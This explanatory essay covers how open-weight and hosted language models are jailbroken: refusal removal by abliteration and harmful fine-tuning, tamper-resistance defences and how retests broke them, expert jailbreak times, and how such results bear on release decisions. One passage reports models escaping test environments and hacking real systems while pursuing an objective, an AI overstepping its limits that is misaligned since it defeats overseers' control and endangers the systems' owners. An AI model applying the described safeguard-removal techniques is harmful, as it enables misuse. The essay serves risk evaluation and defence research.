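Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which gives them indirect control over its weights. Kowal and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o this way. The host still runs the model and can monitor what customers do with it, but Qi and colleagues warn that this may be difficult.

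Attackers have the most freedom with an open-weight model. They can change anything in it, run it without filters and attack it as often as they like. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks AI systems at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), said open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

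When a model's weights are open, one skilled person can remove its safeguards and publish the modified version for anyone to download. Young studied ten open-weight models and found that other people had already published versions of nine of them with refusals removed.

An attacker's skill may also matter less as AI improves. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a model can help the attacker with the engineering, resistance to tampering depends mostly on how much the attack costs.

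### Are newer open-weight models harder to jailbreak?

The developer of a recent abliteration method reported that older models lose their refusals easily, while the latest ones resist the standard approach. In November 2026, Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. The test used 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to make the edits, and the WildGuard judge identified refusals.

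Young used two kinds of abliteration. Direction-based methods suppress one or a few refusal directions, like the one Arditi and colleagues found. The optimisation-based method makes a broader edit and doesn't assume that refusal lies along any particular direction. For each model and method, software tried 100 variations of the edit, and Young kept the one that left the fewest refusals on a separate set of prompts, provided that it hardly changed how the model began its answers to harmless prompts.

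The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
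| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer releases were only sometimes harder to jailbreak. The newer Mistral model refused far more often than its predecessor before the edits, but no more often after them. The two OLMo models refused about equally often before the edits. The newer one kept many more of its refusals after direction-based removal, but not after optimisation-based removal.

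Results differed even among the direction-based methods. After one method, the older OLMo model refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one refused 65.0%, while after another the refusal rates were 27.3% and 41.7%. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model retained 27 percentage points more refusal than the older one after one direction-based method and 5 points less after another.

Young's limits on the search also made some models look more resistant than they are to people with more time or more tolerance for side effects. Young tested eight abliterated models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. Young's best version of the newer OLMo model refused 10.8% of the prompts, while a public version refused 0.7%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 14.0% and 1.4%. The public versions differed more from the original models, but their average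 ability stayed within a point of the originals'.

The source of the prompts affected the size of the difference between models and could reverse it. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on the public sets of harmful requests. In the larger Qwen pair, the increase in retained refusal after optimisation-based removal was 41 points on the public sets and 8 on the code requests.

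The optimisation-based results are less certain than the direction-based ones because each comes from a single run per model, while the direction-based figures average several methods. When Young repeated the optimisation-based runs on the small Qwen pair, the newer model's 14-point advantage fell to zero. A version of Qwen3.8-27B that someone else published, made with the same method and default settings, refused 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's. Using that version instead would cut the 34-point increase in the table to about 20 points. Young modelled the variation between runs in two ways. Among the four larger pairs, only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal clearly exceeded that variation under both approaches.

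A response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Across the edited versions of the eight larger models, WildGuard labelled 32.3% of responses as refusals, and HarmBench's classifier judged 75.1% of the rest harmful, which leaves about 17% of all responses in neither group. Some of these may be vague answers, and others may be misclassified. Many responses also hit the length limit, so some may have been cut off before they reached anything harmful.

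On one high-end graphics processor, Young's searches typically took 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. For models of this size, the computing power needed is unlikely to deter many people.

### Defences against abliteration

Ordinary safety training can be shallow, mainly affecting the first few tokens of a response. One defence trains the model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal across many tokens and makes it harder to suppress with one edit. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that this defence cut abliteration's success rate from 70–80% to under 10%, as Young reports in the earlier comparison of abliteration tools.

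Developers can also suppress the refusal direction repeatedly and at random during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. According to Young, this reportedly cut the success rate of attacks by about 95%. A related method that also trains the model against such suppression lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%.

Developers can also expect that someone will remove a model's refusals, and train it beforehand to give false answers to dangerous requests once they are gone. The jailbreak would then look like a complete success if testers measured only the compliance rate, even though most of the answers were wrong, so they would have to check whether the answers were correct to see that the defence had worked.

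These results come from the researchers who designed the defences. Most of the defences target attacks that first estimate a refusal direction, so Young recommends testing them against optimisation-based removal, which doesn't need one. Until someone does, the reported figures are evidence mainly about the attacks the designers tried.

### Defences against further training

Other defences are designed to make a model withstand harmful fine-tuning. Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise, so that an attacker has less to recover. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

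Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model to stay safe after simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers could not remove these safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update to the weights. The version that received most attention aimed to remove weapons-related knowledge from the model, so the main test was its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

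Qi and colleagues retested the public versions of the RepNoise and TAR models. They began with the developers' own code and attacks and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful attack run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as a model without the defence. The TAR model's accuracy on biology questions started at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Each of the three attacks they repeated raised it above 60% in the most successful of five runs, close to the original model's score.

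The developers' published results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so they were accurate for the runs the developers had done. But a defence that usually holds can still fail against an attacker who tries several times and keeps the best result. If an attack works in 30% of independent runs, the chance that it works at least once in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Other small changes affected the results. Both defences did worse when Qi and colleagues used standard training software instead of the developers' own. An early version of TAR scored near 25% in the usual test format, but over 45% when they asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The original test had failed to detect knowledge the model still had.

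TAR's developers released a second version that didn't have this problem, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school maths, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. Its rate of harmful answers on one set of general requests also rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. Testing only knowledge relevant to weapons would have missed this damage.

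A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still be useful. If it stops ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally weakening safeguards, it would help the many developers who adapt open-weight models with no bad intentions. Qi and colleagues ask only that a defence's developers say which kind of protection they are claiming.

### Getting around the defences without training

A model that resists harmful fine-tuning may have no protection against methods that don't involve training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this on TAR and on SEAM, a defence designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful material. They applied both defences to Llama 3.1 8B and then abliterated it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after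 abliteration.

| Set of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered little protection against abliteration. TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what seems to be the same HarmBench test. Kuo and colleagues trained their own defended models to refuse harmful requests. TAR's developers had reported only marginal success using it for that purpose, so these results don't show how well TAR removes knowledge about weapons.

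The percentages in the table are also higher than any single jailbroken model would reach, because Kuo and colleagues created up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted an attack as successful if any of them answered the request. They also tested single edits on AdvBench. An edit chosen at random got harmful answers to 4% of requests from the SEAM model and 13% from the TAR model. When they instead chose the edit by trying the options on other requests, the rates rose to 84% for SEAM and 30% for TAR. SEAM therefore looks more robust than TAR only if the attacker doesn't test the edits first.

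Kuo and colleagues also tried training a model to resist abliteration along with other attacks, but this lowered the success of their attacks by only 10 to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, since people who run a model themselves can often get around its safeguards more easily without changing its weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

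If dangerous material was filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker who wants that knowledge from the model has to teach it the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. By their account, safeguards added after the main training had rarely survived more than a few hundred steps. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

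Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text didn't bring back the missing knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering may therefore be particularly useful against accidental damage to safeguards.

Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and their accompanying data cost over $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information. But nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need, so it's hard to estimate what a real attack would cost.

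Circuit breaking made it harder for filtered models to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either defence did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were small, and they had no chat training, so the experiment measured knowledge rather than refusal. Filtering is probably better at keeping a model from learning specialised knowledge than from learning persuasion, since a model can hardly learn to write well without also learning how people argue.

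### Expert effort against hosted models

For hosted models, testers often measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on many requests. AISI found that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort this took. Davies puts the times at about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. AISI has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

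The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers seem to have put most of their effort into the dangers that worry them most. Using the 5-hour figure to measure the whole model's robustness would badly overstate its protection against other harms, such as fraud.

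Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the models in Davies's analysis resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to the work developers put into safeguards, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

More recent tests also show large differences between companies. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. In July, FAR.AI tested four hosted models under identical conditions on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while the attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A larger budget or a different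 attack might have succeeded against those two models.

The times testers take to break different models' safeguards are hard to compare because the testers had different goals. Trajectory Labs testers spent about 74 hours trying to get a complete, working cyberattack from Claude Fable 5.1, which is much more than hacking advice. They didn't get one using Fable alone, but that doesn't show that Fable is twelve times as robust as the ChatGPT model whose safeguards failed in six hours.

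Expert hours can also become outdated as a measure of how hard safeguards are to remove. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, attackers may need less time and skill than before. However, AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so they can try to fix them. A fix to a hosted model can protect every user at once, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version.

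## What the comparison can support in a release decision

A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't take back weights it has published. The same test results can therefore support offering a model as a hosted service and count against releasing its weights.

### Four possible results

Bowen and colleagues propose basing release decisions on two tests. Testing a helpful-only or jailbroken version shows whether the model has a dangerous capability, and testing the safeguarded version shows whether it refuses dangerous requests.

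| Dangerous capability | Refusal | Offering a hosted service | Releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Absent | Weak | May be safe, but safeguards need work before a more capable model | May be safe, for the same reason |
| Present | Strong | May be safe with restricted access | Unsafe |
| Present | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

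The decision to release weights depends almost entirely on capability, because attackers can remove the refusals. Yet developers of open-weight models have often reported mainly the released version's refusal rate, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out. For a hosted service, both capability and refusal rate matter.

The safety gap can't replace the two tests, because it is small both for a harmless model and for a dangerous one that complies with nearly everything even with its safeguards on. The harmless model may be safe to publish, while the dangerous one shouldn't be available in any form.

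This table doesn't measure how well a model's refusals hold up against determined attackers, so Bowen and colleagues recommend a separate test of how easily people can get around the safeguards. Even if a capable model refuses well, they would want its developer to protect the weights from theft and to have highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune it.

### How a threshold changes the verdict

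Bowen and colleagues tried their framework on four hosted models from 2024. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability from the released models' accuracy on WMDP's roughly 400 chemistry questions. To measure refusal, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept only the 39 that a classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Verdict if 60% accuracy is too dangerous | Verdict if up to 80% is acceptable |
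|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards before any release | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards for future models |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | May be safe as a hosted service | May be safe even with open weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights | May be safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights | May be safe even with open weights |

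Raising the threshold reclassifies GPT-4o from the worst of the four cases to an acceptable one, and o1 from a model that should stay hosted to one whose weights might be safe to publish, although neither model has changed. To choose between 60% and 80%, a developer would need evidence linking scores on harmless chemistry questions to someone's ability to make a weapon, which this study wasn't designed to provide. Bowen and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, not as a safety assessment.

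The line between strong and weak refusal is just as debatable. A compliance rate of 10 to 15% on 39 requests means a model answered about five of them, and the 95% interval for five answers runs from about 6% to 27%. If a model complies with 12% of dangerous requests and each outcome is independent, someone who asks ten different questions has a 72% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that counts as strong refusal depends on how much harm a single answer could do.

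### From capability to risk

The case against releasing a model because its jailbroken version is dangerous has three premises:

1. The jailbroken version shows what an attacker could get from the model.
2. Attackers can obtain such a version, or something close to it.
3. The harm this would add, beyond what attackers can already do with existing alternatives, is large enough to matter.

If all three are true, the release creates a serious risk. Comparing the safeguarded and jailbroken versions provides evidence mainly for the first.

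### What an attacker could get

Removing refusals usually leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, as the safety gap results showed, so testing a jailbroken version gives a better estimate of what an attacker could get than testing the released one. But that estimate may be too low, because someone who has the weights can also train the model in a particular subject and connect it to tools. When Wallace and colleagues tried this with one of OpenAI's models, its biology scores rose both because it stopped refusing and because it could browse the web.

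Bowen and colleagues would therefore leave a conservative margin for error. That seems sensible, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be, because it has to cover abilities the testers failed to find.

The estimate may also be too high, because a person who gets correct answers to harmless test questions may still lack the materials or practical skill to do harm. This is probably the best objection to the first premise, and better elicitation (drawing out more of the model's ability) doesn't address it. Addressing it requires tests closer to the real task, such as the expert trials in biology, but such tests are expensive and hard to publish.

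Zhu and colleagues advise developers against assuming that jailbreaking would damage the model too much for an attacker to benefit, unless someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

Most of the jailbreaks tested don't get past the filters that Anthropic now uses, which is a good reason to doubt the exact figures for lost capability. But this does little to support the developer's argument, because attackers can look for a jailbreak that only slightly reduces the model's capability.

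### Whether attackers can get it

This premise is in little doubt for open-weight models, since people have already published jailbroken copies of many of them. It is much less certain for hosted models. Bowen and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get a jailbroken version: jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning services, and theft of the weights by hackers or insiders. With any of these, the attacker has to get past defences that a helpful-only model in a developer's test doesn't have. The helpful-only result shows what could happen if every safeguard failed, which may be far from what a typical attacker would manage.

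A safeguard that nearly always works may not be enough for a very popular service. If a service has 500 million users and one in a million wants to use it for serious harm, that is 500 people. Safeguards that stop 99% of them would still let five through. Society could probably cope with that if the five were committing fraud, but might not if even one of them got working instructions for a biological weapon.

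A company that hosts a model can at least search for those five people and close their accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't revoke access to an open-weight model this way.

### Harms that need no jailbreak

All three premises concern people who ask for something the safeguarded version would refuse, but much harmful activity doesn't require such requests. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders often need the same skills. The released version of OpenAI's open-weight model never refused a task in the company's cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores there. If a tester found no difference between the two versions, that would show that the safeguards had no effect on the scores, but not how dangerous the model was.

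The experiments on conspiracy theories had the same problem, because the safeguarded GPT-4o would already argue for the theories. A persuasive model can do harm at scale without a jailbreak.

Models can also do harm that nobody asked for. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), companies found in summer 2026 that models had escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. A test of how a model responds to harmful requests would miss this behavior. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is designed for misuse and that models with harmful aims of their own need other tests.

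### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

A dangerous capability adds little risk if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss-120b was below this threshold. But attackers could change its weights, so OpenAI also investigated whether they could train it to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

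Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, they made one version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity or, with web access, in biology.

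The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology-trained version did better than the rough expert score of 20%. That version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The team compared these scores with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's biology tests, the biology-trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.

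The team also tested three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology-trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models the same training, though an attacker could, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

After cybersecurity training, the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Many failures had causes unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

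However, an attacker can keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching for flaws in public source code on their own computer, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

Three outside reviewers (the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) checked the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. Its changes included adding a test of protocol troubleshooting whose answers weren't online and more training data for that skill. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the adversarially trained versions didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released the weights.

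This was a much more demanding test than measuring refusals, or even than removing them. It is good evidence that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's threshold at the time, though OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision about its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a skilled attacker might have done better.

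They also raise the possibility that attackers could restore biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. One comparison suggests that this wouldn't quickly improve the model's biology performance by much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After similar training to stop refusing, the two models performed about equally well in biology.

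### Why a comparison with rivals expires

If OpenAI was right that gpt-oss couldn't give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, that would be true whatever other models existed. Its conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the alternatives could become outdated, because it depended on what those alternatives were in August 2025.

The open models available for comparison changed even while OpenAI was testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the adversarially trained gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the adversarially trained gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous.

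Once gpt-oss was released, the next developer could cite it as an existing alternative. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each can truthfully argue that its model adds little, but together they raise the score available to attackers by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual increase and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

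A comparison can also become outdated because attackers' alternatives get worse. If companies improve the safeguards on their hosted models, an open-weight model released earlier will give attackers a greater advantage over using those hosted models, because it can still do everything it could before.

The comparison with o3 had this uncertainty from the start. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, which attackers didn't have. This version represented the most help someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers could get less help from o3 than the comparison implied.

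The reviewers had suggested testing a scenario in which an attacker uses a stronger hosted model for most of a project and turns to an open-weight model only when the hosted one refuses. OpenAI decided against the test because its hosted models seldom refused the harmless questions that made up most of its evaluations, so it expected to learn little. That was a fair reason, but it also shows a weakness in the evaluations. An open-weight model may be most useful to an attacker on the tasks that hosted models refuse, and harmless questions can't measure its value there.

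A claim about added risk should state its date and list the alternatives, and developers should repeat the comparison for each new release. The gpt-oss results can't justify releasing a more capable model today. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High capability threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Whether one good argument is enough

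A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Some people think a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing safety case. On this view, the released version doesn't need to refuse if the helpful-only version can't do anything dangerous, and its hidden abilities don't matter if it reliably refuses.

Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers and governments plan. Measuring refusals in a harmless model shows whether its safeguards are likely to work in a more capable successor. For a model that refuses well, measuring its capabilities shows how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed.

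This reply is reasonable, but it partly changes the subject by explaining why the second test is useful, not why a developer needs it to decide on this release. If a thorough test shows, by a comfortable margin, that a model has no dangerous capability, that seems enough to rule out serious misuse in the areas tested. The refusal test adds most when the capability result is close to the threshold or the testers may have missed something.

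The argument from refusal is harder to make on its own. It fails for open-weight models. For a hosted model, the developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough given what the model could do without them. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break might be adequate for a model that can help commit petty fraud but badly inadequate for one that can help start a pandemic. So the developer has to either measure capability or assume the worst about it.

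Doing both tests carries one real risk, because a highly capable helpful-only model is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think strict security and limited access can manage this risk.

### What laws and companies ask for

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few covered both versions of a model. They praised OpenAI's report on o1 for covering both. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous-capability results only for the version with safeguards, even though customers could fine-tune some Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data.

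Bowen and colleagues want companies to be required to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and to let government testers use helpful-only versions. The public could receive less detail, such as only whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

Lawmakers haven't consistently asked for this comparison. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, without specifying tests of both versions. The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly require the comparison either, but it leaves many details to a Code of Practice, whose second draft would have made developers compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues welcomed that clause but cautioned that later drafts might drop it, so it isn't evidence of what developers must do now. Article 92 of the Act lets authorities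 evaluate models themselves, with access to source code if necessary.

Companies have also set their own standards. OpenAI has said that tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious person could modify it, including fine-tuning. Such tests go further than comparing the safeguarded and jailbroken versions, because they cover abilities that an attacker might add. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also commits to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from highly capable models. A capability test can show that a model needs these safeguards, but OpenAI has to test the safeguards themselves to know whether they are sufficient.

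In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the model, and evaluators working inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. To make the comparison that Bowen and colleagues want under these rules, the testers would need a version of each model without its safeguards.

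Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing risk is immature. One dispute could be over where to set the cutoff. In the chemistry study, a regulator who chose 60% would have blocked GPT-4o, and one who chose 80% might have allowed it.

In a passage of the essay that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

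The pause on general release, which depends on the filters, is easy to confuse with a second delay in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the second delay, of at least six weeks, applies to training, although CyberScoop describes a six-week delay to a model's release.

Anthropic couldn't determine when to end that pause by comparing a helpful-only model with a safety-trained one, because the filters are outside the weights. The company has to test the complete hosted system against people trying to get past it. Amodei's statement about the pause doesn't define the standard the filters have to meet, so outsiders can't use it to judge how far the filters fell short.
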